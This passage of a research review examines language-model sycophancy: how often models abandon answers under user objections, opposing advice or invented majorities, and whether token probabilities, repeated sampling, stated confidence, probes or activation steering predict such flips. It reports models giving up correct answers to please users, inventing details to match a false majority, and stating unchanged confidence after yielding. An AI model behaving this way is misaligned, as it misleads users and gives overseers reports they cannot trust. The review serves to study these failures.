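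Merely reading an option's letter may cause part of this unwarranted influence, as it did in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. Kumaran and colleagues did not control for this, because their neutral adviser named no option.

They also divided each observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule predicts. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. The other models were similar:

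| Model | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed under opposing advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, observed change ÷ Bayesian change | Supporting advice, observed change ÷ Bayesian change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured | Not measured |

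OpenAI did not release o1-preview's scores, so the researchers could not calculate its confidence. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, and the researchers did not analyse this model further. Showing GPT-4o its initial answer did little to stop it from changing that answer after opposing advice, but reduced the rate of changes from 35.2% to 0.7% when the adviser gave no answer.

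The gap between the ratios for opposing and supporting advice arises partly because they are calculated from changes in probability. An answer that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points but can lose 80. Suppose a model gives advice from a 70% accurate adviser three times the correct weight, measured in log-odds. Opposing advice would then lower its confidence from 80% to 24% instead of 63%, which is 3.3 times the correct change. Supporting advice would raise it to 98% instead of 90%, which is 1.8 times the correct change. The observed ratio for supporting advice is lower still, so the asymmetry is probably real but smaller than it looks.

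People more often err in the other direction. Participants in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* gave their own view an average weight of 0.86 against a machine's prediction. Those in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) tended either to ignore advice or to accept it outright.

Gemma overreacts to advice and is overconfident in answers it has already given, and these two errors can cancel out. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice left its confidence an average of 30 points below the Bayesian figure. When the answer was visible, its confidence ended up about 9 points too high. The larger model, Gemma 3 27B, was off by less than 1 point when its answer was visible, but this was because the two errors offset each other, not because it weighed the advice accurately.

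### Confidence as a threshold

The confidence Gemma needed to keep its answer rose with the adviser's stated accuracy, so this threshold depends on the adviser as well as the model. At a confidence of 0.9, Gemma would usually keep its answer against an adviser described as 50% accurate, but would more often than not change it if the adviser was described as 60% accurate.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the change from switching to staying as cliff-like, but the slopes they report suggest a gentler transition. They fitted S-shaped curves with slopes between −11.8 and −18.5. At a stated accuracy of 60%, and assuming the curves' upper limit is close to 100%, models would switch at least 98% of the time from answers held with a confidence of 0.6, and still 21% to 31% of the time from answers held with a confidence of 0.99. The curve looks steep partly because the graph plots confidence as a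 probability, so the small step from 0.92 to 0.99 hides a near doubling in log-odds, from 2.4 to 4.6.

The paper also reports an R-squared of 0.96 for the relation between initial confidence and changes of mind. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for. This regression pooled every condition and included the experimental factors as well as confidence, such as the type of advice and whether the answer was visible. Going by the average rates, those two factors would account for about 55% of the variation in individual outcomes even if confidence had no predictive value. The 0.96 therefore doesn't show that confidence predicts changes almost perfectly, or that it predicts them much better than in Hu and Qu's study, where the AUROC was 0.62.

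Kumaran and colleagues do not say whether the regression used individual trials or averages. A single answer either changes or stays the same, so a linear regression on individual trials could reach an R-squared of 0.96 only by predicting nearly every outcome correctly and with near certainty. Averages are much easier to fit, and the paper's graphs average the answers within each confidence group. The S-shaped curves, which also have an R-squared of 0.96, fit group averages of at least 50 trials each.

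A fair comparison with Hu and Qu would need an AUROC for a single condition, such as opposing advice at 60% accuracy with the first answer hidden. The paper's later analysis doesn't allow that comparison either, because it predicts changes from confidence, advice and visibility together. It does show that the pattern extends beyond latitude questions, since weights estimated from four-option factual questions also fitted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems well.

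### Newer models and stated accuracy

Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old, and no newer study repeats the whole design on a current frontier model, though several test parts of it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families how often a predictor was right on four-option questions, then gave them its answer. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its answer should have no effect, and if a predictor is never right, the models should rule out its answer. Both models still became substantially more likely to choose the predicted answer, even when the predictor's stated accuracy was zero.

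The models could respond to negative information in words, since the hint "the answer is not (X)" made them less likely to choose X, but they seem to have had trouble with what a low number implies. This supports the view that Gemma 3's response to a coin-tossing adviser was not peculiar to one older model, although the newer models were even smaller.

Larger models vary in how much they respond to a source's stated accuracy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from a source that it described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By the paper's measure, a Gemma model followed 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of these answers, respectively. A Claude model followed 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's rate barely changed, at 7.4%, 7.0% and 9.6%. These rates alone don't show which model weighed the source best, because the test did not take the models' confidence into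 account. A model that is 95% sure of an answer is right to keep it when a 90% accurate source disagrees.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence, but studied the decision to ask for advice. Seven open-weight models could answer a question themselves or use an expert's answer. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, as they should. With no penalty for asking, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Six of the models stated the expert's accuracy correctly every time they were asked, so they could read the number but made little use of it in deciding.

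### Why models overreact

A model could overreact to advice because it gives the advice too much weight or because it gives its own starting margin too little. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the second possibility. They showed models various wrong results for arithmetic problems and compared the margins before and after. If *m* is the original margin and *s* the effect of the suggestion itself, their account is roughly

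$$\text{margin after}=w\,m-s$$

A rational answerer has a *w* of 1, but *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. A *w* of 0.4 shrinks a margin of 2 to 0.8 and a margin of 10 to 4 before the suggestion itself has any effect, so the push grows with the margin. Confidence still protects an answer, but a model needs much more of it than Bayes' rule requires.

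Discounting alone can't explain why Gemma 3 switched when its adviser was at chance, because shrinking a positive margin never makes it negative. If Gemma kept 43% of its margin, and any opposing answer took away 0.52 in log-odds beyond the push that the adviser's accuracy justified, its switching points would be 0.77, 0.90 and 0.96. Kumaran and colleagues observed 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. The close fit is only suggestive, since two adjustable numbers can fit three points quite easily. A model that kept its whole margin but exaggerated the adviser's reliability could switch at the same points.

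Guo and colleagues found almost no discounting. In their models, a hint shifted the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount whatever that answer's starting probability, which corresponds to a *w* between 0.9 and 1.1. Their methods differ in ways that could matter. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers estimated probabilities from hundreds of repeated runs instead of from scores. They also restricted this analysis to suggested answers with a starting probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes cases where a model is nearly certain.

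The shift did vary between questions, and much of this variation was predictable. Guo and colleagues attributed the same suggestion to a professor, a friend or a dog. In three models, questions that produced a large shift for a friend also tended to produce one for a dog, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Measuring a model's response to one source, as well as its confidence, could therefore help predict which answers another source will overturn better than confidence alone.

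The Bayesian comparison assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the model's. Real advisers may not meet this assumption, because models trained on similar data often make similar errors. Kawada and Kellis found that Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone else suggested it, compared with 6% for other wrong answers that were equally far from the truth. An adviser that shares a model's errors can therefore be much more persuasive when wrong than its overall accuracy would suggest.

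## Repeated sampling and stated confidence as predictors in models

People who can't see a commercial model's token probabilities can still estimate its confidence by asking it the same question many times or asking how confident it is. Repeated sampling has the better record so far at predicting which answers will change, because models change an answer much more readily when they give it only some of the time. There is less evidence on stated confidence because most studies that collected it didn't check whether it predicted these changes.

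### Asking the same question 21 times

Huang and Zhang tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral accounts like the one about the wound. They first asked each model to judge each account 21 times in separate conversations. If *p* is the share of runs that gave one of the two verdicts, they measure how close the account lies to the model's boundary between verdicts as

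$$u = 1-|2p-1|$$

*u* is 0 if all 21 runs agreed and would be 1 if they split evenly. Huang and Zhang classify an account as near the boundary if *u* is at least 0.35, which requires at least four of the 21 answers to differ from the majority.

They then replayed one of the model's answers followed by a line from the user, and compared the result with their usual control, which omits the line. Across ten of the models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger near the boundary than on accounts where all 21 runs agreed. For "I don't think your answer is right", the gap was 36.5 points. Nine of the ten models clearly showed the gap with both lines, and the tenth, Opus 5, didn't yield at any level of consistency.

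After subtracting the control, the opposing opinion changed 91.7% of Sonnet 5's answers near the boundary and 17.5% of those on which all its runs had agreed. But only ten accounts were near the boundary, while the reported averages imply that about 210 of the 240 had unanimous runs. The unanimous accounts therefore produced about 60% of the total effect on Sonnet 5, and the ten near the boundary about 15%. In the three models that opinions affected most, the unanimous share was between 53 and 60%, so checking only the answers that varied between runs would miss more than half of the changes that pressure caused in those models.

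One reason is that 21 identical answers can come from very different margins. An answer with 95% probability has a margin of only 2.9, but a model will still give it 21 times in a row about a third of the time. An answer with 99.99% probability has a margin of 9.2, and its 21 runs look the same. Telling these two answers apart would take about a hundred runs, and telling 99.9% from 99.99% would take thousands.

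Both of Sonnet 5's figures could be roughly accounted for if the user's opinion lowered the log-odds of every answer by about 3. An answer's probability would then fall from 99% to 83%, so about one such answer in six would change, or from 76% to 14%, so most such answers would change. The large gap between consistent and wavering answers therefore doesn't imply that the user's opinion had a larger effect on the log-odds of the wavering ones. This calculation ignores any extra support an answer gains from being visible in the conversation.

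Keeping a model's earlier answer visible can greatly reduce how often the model changes it. On difficult arithmetic, a fresh run of Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash would have disagreed with the model's earlier answer 27 to 41% of the time. When the earlier answer was visible and the user only asked for a final one, these models changed at most 1.1% of their answers. Sampling in fresh conversations therefore measures how often a model would arrive at an answer, which can differ greatly from how firmly it keeps an answer it has already given.

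Sampling also shows which way an answer is likely to move. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed a verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its runs. A user who then argued for the model's usual verdict raised the rate of change by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of the ten models. Much of this was a return to the usual verdict, and the user's exact wording made little difference. A benchmark that samples one answer per question will sometimes pick a minority answer and then count the model's return to its usual one as sycophancy.

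Consistency also has to be measured on the model whose resistance is being predicted, because a question that one model answers the same way every time may be one that another answers inconsistently. The models mostly agreed on which accounts leaned towards "wrong", with a typical correlation of 0.92 between two models' shares of verdicts. They agreed only weakly on which accounts were hard to decide, with a correlation of 0.25.

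Huang and Zhang added the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, after they had settled the main design. It changed 2 of 24,000 answers when they replayed the first one it had given. With so few changes, any measure of confidence has little to predict. The few other changes came mostly from its minority verdicts, where objections and insults changed 16 answers in 1,100 replays.

### Opinions and bare challenges affect different models

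Huang and Zhang used three opposing opinions, from hesitant to certain, and three bare challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "I'm certain your answer is not right." The models' rankings under any two of the opinions correlated at 0.82 on average, and under any two of the challenges at 0.88. Between an opinion and a challenge, the average correlation was −0.01. Four models show the difference, in percentage points above the control:

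| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable") | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Each model started with the same answers and the same consistency under both lines, so consistency can't explain why an opinion affects GPT-5 mini eight times as much as a challenge does. That difference comes from the type of pressure. Consistency can still help predict which of the model's answers will change under a given type of pressure.

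The effect of the user's confidence varied by model. Sonnet 5 changed more answers as the user became more confident (19, 26 and 31 points), but Haiku 4.5 changed fewer (36, 14 and 11 points). In the open models that De Marez and colleagues tested, more confident users had more influence on average.

The separation between opinions and challenges also depends partly on how researchers collect the final answer. When Huang and Zhang asked a yes-or-no question instead of letting the model reply freely, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.65. Pressure made models say "no" more often however the question was worded, which inflated the correlation. When they counted only the wording in which a model had to say "yes" to change its verdict, the correlation was 0.34.

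### When wavering leads to a correction

Moral accounts have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic. In each problem, two counters change by fixed rules over many rounds, and the model has to say whether the first counter ends above or below some number. They estimated consistency from 16 runs, and chose the numbers so that a model's answers would often be split between "above" and "below".

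The consequences of a split differed between arithmetic and moral questions. Near its boundary, GPT-5 mini yielded to a fairly confident opinion on moral accounts about 65 percentage points more often than in the control, but on arithmetic only about 4 points more often. Haiku 4.5 yielded on almost all the arithmetic problems, 68 to 75 points more often than in the control. A threshold such as "trust answers that recur in 90% of runs" would therefore need a separate check for each kind of task and each model.

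Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 also changed their arithmetic answers differently. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points under the opinion and 65 under the challenge. It wrote out the calculation in 15% of control replies, but in 70 to 91% of replies under most of the user's lines. Of the replies that included the calculation, 85 to 94% ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones under the opinion, mostly without showing any work. An answer with low consistency is easy to change, but whether the change improves it depends on how the model responds to the pressure.

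High consistency is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement among repeated runs with correctness in twelve combinations of models and question sets. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never above 0.6. On half of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of a small model's runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong for half of those questions. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement on GPQA and the weakest link between agreement and correctness. Models may resist pressure to change their consistent wrong answers as much as their consistent right ones.

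### What models say about their own confidence

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the tendency to keep an answer in three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2). They asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, in a separate session, replied to each answer with "Please think again carefully."

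On 250 questions about whether an argument was logically valid, GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100. When asked to think again, it changed 83% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%. Because the scores were all the same, they couldn't separate the answers it changed from those it kept, so their AUROC is 0.5 by definition.

The scores varied more on 187 questions about causes, such as whether a nurse's mistake caused a patient's premature death. The table splits the answers at a score of 95. The AUROC in the last column is calculated from the published percentages for this split alone, so the full scores might give a somewhat higher AUROC.

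| Model | Kept, score below 95 | Kept, score 95 or above | AUROC for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 93% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27% | 42% | 0.55 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0% | 16% | 0.58 |

Higher scores went with fewer changes in all three models, but only GPT-4o's difference was statistically significant. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o kept 77% of the answers it was less sure of, while Mistral kept only 16% of those to which it gave a score of 95 or more. A stated confidence of 95 therefore means little to a user who doesn't know how that model reacts to being questioned. (Asking for the score just before the challenge also changed how often models kept their answers, so researchers need separate sessions to treat it as a pure measurement.)

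In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four later models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they sent one of three replies in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", or a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. They scored the ratings by adding the rating for each right answer, subtracting it for each wrong one, and averaging over all questions. The last column shows the score each model would have received by answering "100" every time.

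| Model | Right first answers | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" | Confidence score | Score for always saying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | +69.0 | +69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | +42.7 | +33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | +39.4 | +31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | −8.9 | −27.0 |

The score Saadat and Nemzer use mostly rewards accuracy. Gemini would have scored just as well by claiming complete certainty about everything, so its +69.0 is no evidence that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer nevertheless treat this score as a sign of well-aligned confidence and connect it with the model's stability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did score higher than they would have by claiming complete certainty, but these two models gave up the most right answers.

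Their results also show why one rating can't predict how much a model will yield. GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 23% when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7% when asked and 71% when told it was wrong. Each model's first answers and confidence ratings were the same for both challenges. The study had no control in which the user just asked for the answer again, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the challenge.

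*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* offers more direct support for stated confidence as a predictor of resistance. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 before and during several rounds of persuasion. Ratings that started at 4 or 5 declined slowly, while those that started between 1 and 3 often fell almost to zero by the second round. However, the same rating serves as both predictor and outcome. A rating that starts at 2 would reach zero sooner than one that starts at 5 even if every argument lowered both by the same amount.

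### Changed answers with unchanged confidence

Stated confidence might still serve as a warning after a model has yielded, if the model reported less confidence in its new answer. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models that can read images. Each model answered an open-ended question about a computer-generated picture, justified its answer and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. It then saw three other answers and gave a final one. In one condition, the three answers came from real models. In another, they were invented, identical and always opposed to the model's answer.

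The invented majority made models abandon between 10 and 61% of their right answers, beyond the changes seen in a control. Average stated confidence changed by at most 0.079 in any model or condition, and by less than 0.03 in 24 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up about two thirds of its right answers to the invented majority, while its average confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951. In one published example, one model kept the right answer and another abandoned it and described three holes that were not in the picture. Both models reported a confidence of 0.99 before and after.

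These averages don't rule out a useful signal in single answers. If confidence fell by 0.1 in half of a model's answers and rose by 0.1 in the other half, the average would stay the same, but the individual ratings might still show which answers had changed. Jawaid and colleagues do not report confidence separately for changed and unchanged answers. Many ratings are also missing for two of the models because their replies were cut off.

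Across the eight models with nearly complete ratings, the rank correlation between average starting confidence and the rate of yielding to the invented majority is about −0.2. This is in the expected direction, but with only eight models it could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which started at 0.95, gave up few right answers, and Claude Opus 5, which started at 0.75, gave up only slightly more.

The same researchers also asked five questions about each picture, ranging from reading off a detail to predicting what would follow if part of the picture changed. After a user's false objection, Grok 4.6 abandoned 2% of its right answers to the simplest question and 26% of its right answers to the last. Four other models abandoned between 57% and 78% on every question. Difficulty is only an indirect sign of margin, but if the simpler questions have larger margins, then a larger margin makes Grok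 less likely to abandon a right answer and makes little difference in the other four, as in the chatbots that Yao and colleagues called compliant.

Vamosi (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, also found that models often became more confident after adopting an opponent's answer. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters debated more than 10,000 questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their own answer reported no loss of confidence. Models gave in more often when the opponent stated higher confidence, much as people do. The prompt had told the models to be confident, and their ratings never fell below 60%, which limited how much doubt the ratings could show.

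### Four signals in the same conversations

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four possible measures of confidence through the same conversations. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions, of which the model first answered 119 correctly. The four signals were:

- Stated confidence, which the model writes as a number.
- Sequence likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
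- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Tran trained the probe to separate right first answers from wrong ones, then kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation.
- P(True), the probability that the model chooses "true" over "false" when asked to judge its own answer.

After the first answer, the user asked again, agreed, or objected and named either a wrong or a right answer. The table gives the average change in each signal on a scale from 0 to 1.

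| Signal | User asked again | User agreed | User objected with a wrong answer | User objected with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell after every reply, even when the user agreed. Tran attributes the drop to the number of turns rather than to anything the user said. The drop is specific to this model, as stated confidence in Microsoft's Phi-4 rose after all four replies. Sequence likelihood rose most when the user gave no new answer, probably because a model assigns high probability to text it has already written.

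The probe's output rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again, and by 0.64 on wrong answers that the user corrected. It fell when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Tran trained the probe to detect correct answers, but it seems to track whichever answer the model keeps, and could therefore measure firmness. The result is fragile, however. On questions outside the probe's training data, the rise on persistent errors appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in four other models.

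P(True) hardly moved unless the user supplied a wrong answer. When the model then gave up a right answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Since P(True) can't exceed 1, the model must have given the answers it had just adopted an average probability of at most 0.15 of being true. This looks like public compliance in people. The models that Hu and Qu tested gave high token probabilities to the wrong answers they switched to, so the probability of writing an answer can apparently be high while the probability of judging it true is low. Only 30 answers changed in this way in Tran's experiment, too few to support a general rule.

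The signals also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Before the user's objection, sequence likelihood, the probe and P(True) each had an AUROC for correctness of about 0.85, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. After an objection that named a wrong answer, likelihood fell to 0.63 and the probe to 0.65, while stated confidence rose to 0.73 and P(True) stayed at 0.86. A researcher who recorded only one of these signals could therefore conclude that pressure worsens, improves or does not change a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

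Tran also examined 81 wrong answers that the model repeated when asked once to answer again. After four turns of repeated requests, it had corrected only two of them. But when Tran allowed it to abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions, and also on 62% of those it had kept answering correctly. Repeating an answer evidently doesn't mean that the model would still give it if allowed to abstain. Starting a new conversation corrected none of the 81, but this was almost guaranteed, because the model always chose its most probable next token and so would give the same answer to the same prompt.

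When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected 75 to 95% of these persistent errors, depending on the wording. Tran then tested in three other models whether the probe could identify which errors would remain even after the user gave the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, and none differed reliably from chance (0.5).

### Comparing predictors on the same answers

A study comparing how well stated confidence and token probability predict flips has to measure both for the same first answers and then apply the same challenge. Pawitan and Holmes came closest to doing this. For GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, they recorded stated confidence and the probability of the word that decided each answer, such as "yes" or "valid". Both models kept answers with higher probabilities more often on both sets of questions, and Pawitan and Holmes describe this association as consistently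 strong. Stated confidence was more weakly associated with keeping an answer, and on the logic questions it could not predict anything because both models always gave 100.

This favours token probability, and it resembles Bassili's finding that measures taken from how people respond generally predict better than people's own judgments. But Pawitan and Holmes give no AUROC for either measure, and both models are now old. Even at a token probability of about 0.9, the models changed their answers easily when told to think again. The relation between the two measures is also unclear. As printed, GPT-4o's answers with a stated confidence of 95 or more had a lower median token probability (0.977) than its other answers (0.9999), but the two figures may have been swapped by mistake.

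Before running any conversations, Tran registered a prediction that the probe would outperform stated confidence at predicting which answers would be correct after misleading persuasion. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the test was inconclusive. It also measured whether answers were correct after the pressure, rather than whether they had flipped.

Stated confidence could predict flips well even where it is a poor guide to the truth. Kumaran asked models how confident they were in an answer, then let them submit it or abstain. According to Tran's summary, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. This could carry over to flips if keeping an answer in front of a doubtful user is similar to choosing to submit it. But Kumaran didn't put the models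 under pressure, and the persistent errors Tran reports show that a model may repeat an answer it would withhold if it could abstain.

Saadat and Nemzer's published data should allow another test of stated confidence without new conversations. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 gave up 72 correct answers and kept 61, enough to estimate an AUROC to within about 0.09. Gemini 3 Pro gave up only two, so its ratings would provide almost no evidence.

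## Experiments that change a model's confidence or commitment

As with people, confidence could predict which answers a model keeps without causing the model to keep them. For example, easy questions might make a model both confident and hard to mislead. To test whether confidence itself has an effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the question and the challenge the same. Several experiments come close to this by asking the model to rate its confidence, adding reasons to its earlier answer, altering its internal activity or training it further.

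### Asking for a confidence rating with each answer

Petrocelli and colleagues found that people who express the same attitude repeatedly become clearer about it and resist persuasion better. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An looked for a similar effect in six language models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether a text was hateful, then received up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one of the experiment's two versions, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

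Asking for ratings lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and raised it in others. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that ratings lower resistance in general. But some of the changes were very large, and the effect clearly depends on the model. With the plainest form of persuasion, Qwen2.5-7B's resistance score on hateful texts fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, while Mistral 7B's score on general knowledge rose from 8.9% to 45.2%.

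The increases are hard to interpret because the score is the share of all questions on which the model did not go from right to wrong, so a question it got wrong from the start counts as resistance. If asking for a rating made Mistral's initial answers less accurate, its score would have risen even if persuasion worked just as well as before.

When a model changed its answer, its confidence had usually declined first. The average confidence rating for these answers started at 4.2 out of 5 and fell in each round until the change. Huang, Kwak and An suggest that such a decline could serve as an early warning. The decline doesn't show that losing confidence caused the change, because the messages could have lowered the rating and changed the answer separately. Confidence may also fall without persuasion, since Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence also dropped when the user agreed with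 it.

Huang, Kwak and An offer three possible explanations for why stating confidence lowers resistance. It may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect. The ratings may be only loosely connected to whatever keeps an answer stable, unlike people's judgments of their own attitudes. Or the extra task of producing a number may interfere with keeping the answer. A loose connection would explain why ratings don't increase resistance, but not why they reduce it. Researchers could test the interference explanation by asking for an irrelevant number, such as a rating of how difficult the question's wording is to read. If that lowered resistance as much, the effect would have little to do with confidence.

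The manipulation also differs from the human one because Petrocelli's participants repeated their attitude before anyone attacked it, whereas the models rated their confidence during the attack. A model that writes "3 out of 5" is reporting doubt rather than restating its answer. The repetition was meant to make people clearer about their attitudes, but nothing in the model experiment was likely to raise confidence. The finding is therefore better evidence about a way of prompting than about the effects of being confident. A closer equivalent would have the model state its answer several times before the first persuasive message and keep those statements in the conversation.

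### Giving a model reasons for its answer

Huang and Zhang replayed conversations about moral accounts, replacing the model's earlier answer with a bare verdict, a verdict preceded by a rationale the same model had written, or a verdict with a rationale twice as long. A user then disagreed in the study's usual "fairly confident" wording.

Across nine models, the user's opinion changed 3.1 percentage points fewer answers when the model had given a rationale of normal length with its verdict (95% interval 1.8 to 4.3). Four of these models rarely yielded even when they gave a verdict without a rationale, so adding one could make little difference. In the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points. It was clearest in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Sonnet 4.6 yielded slightly more often when its answer included a rationale.

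Much of the benefit came from something other than the argument. Huang and Zhang also tried filler text of similar length, which claimed that the model had thought carefully but gave no reasons. In the four Anthropic models, this filler protected the answer almost as well as the real rationale did, with a difference of 2.2 points. In Haiku 4.5, however, the real rationale reduced yielding to the opinion by 14.2 points more than neutral filler did.

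The rationales had a larger effect when nobody objected. Huang and Zhang tested this with verdicts that a model gave in only a minority of its runs, which a fresh run would contradict 79% of the time. When they inserted such a verdict without a rationale and asked only for a final answer, the model changed it about 42% of the time. With a rationale of normal length, this fell to 31%. But under pressure, the models abandoned these verdicts about equally often with or without a rationale. Text that keeps an answer stable when nobody objects may therefore do little once a user disagrees.

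Reasons were more useful on arithmetic, where a model can check them. On 21 versions of the counter problem, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 either a complete and correct derivation or only the final value and verdict. Pressure raised the rate at which the model abandoned a right answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when it had the derivation, and by 17 to 32 points when it didn't. Sonnet 4.6 typically rechecked a few rounds and kept its answer if it had the derivation, but otherwise it restarted the calculation and often gave up partway.

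A derivation could also keep the model from correcting a wrong answer. When Huang and Zhang introduced an error in one round of the derivation and carried it through to the end, Sonnet 4.6 corrected the answer less often than when it saw only the wrong value, by 29 percentage points after "I don't think your answer is right" and 41 points after "Are you sure?" With the flawed derivation, it still corrected 57% and 38% of answers, respectively, but it abandoned only 6% and 4% of answers with a correct derivation. The model seems to have checked the derivation to some extent, but also to have treated it as a reason to stop checking.

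These results may not generalise far. On six new arithmetic problems, it was unclear whether a correct derivation made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to flip. In Haiku 4.5, the derivation prevented many flips after both challenges but caused more flips when the user stated an opposing opinion.

The experiment matches only part of what psychologists mean by elaboration, because Huang and Zhang gave the model the written product of thinking without making it think more. A closer equivalent would vary how much the model reasons when it faces the pressure.

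In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone and was then told that four other models all preferred a different answer. They measured how often a model kept a correct answer when the others were wrong (resistance) and how often it replaced a wrong answer with the others' correct one (receptivity).

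One study tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, including one that told the model to change its answer only if it could name a reason. Any prompt that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity. The strongest published method, a prompt called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. These prompts seem to have changed how much weight a model gave its first answer without helping it tell good advice from bad.

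Prompting the model to reason first was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. On subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, prompting for reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods. Elaboration in people is similar, in that it helps most when they can judge the merits of an argument. But the models had given their first answers without reasoning, so some of the extra corrections would probably have happened without any input from the other models.

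### Steering confidence inside the network

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In *activation steering*, researchers measure how the activations differ between two situations and add that difference to the model's activations while it responds to another prompt. If the difference represents confidence, adding it should make the model act more confidently, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

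*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, used this method on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered factual questions that offered four answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers selected 25 correct answers that had a large lead over abstaining and 25 that had a small one. They averaged the activations in each group just before the model answered, and subtracted the small-lead average from the large-lead average. They then added or subtracted the resulting steering vector at different strengths on 500 other questions.

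Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, steering it toward lower confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it toward higher confidence reduced it to 7.0%. The added confidence made Gemma answer more questions but didn't give it more knowledge. From the lowest-confidence setting to the highest, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from about 20% to 50%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from about 14% to 43%.

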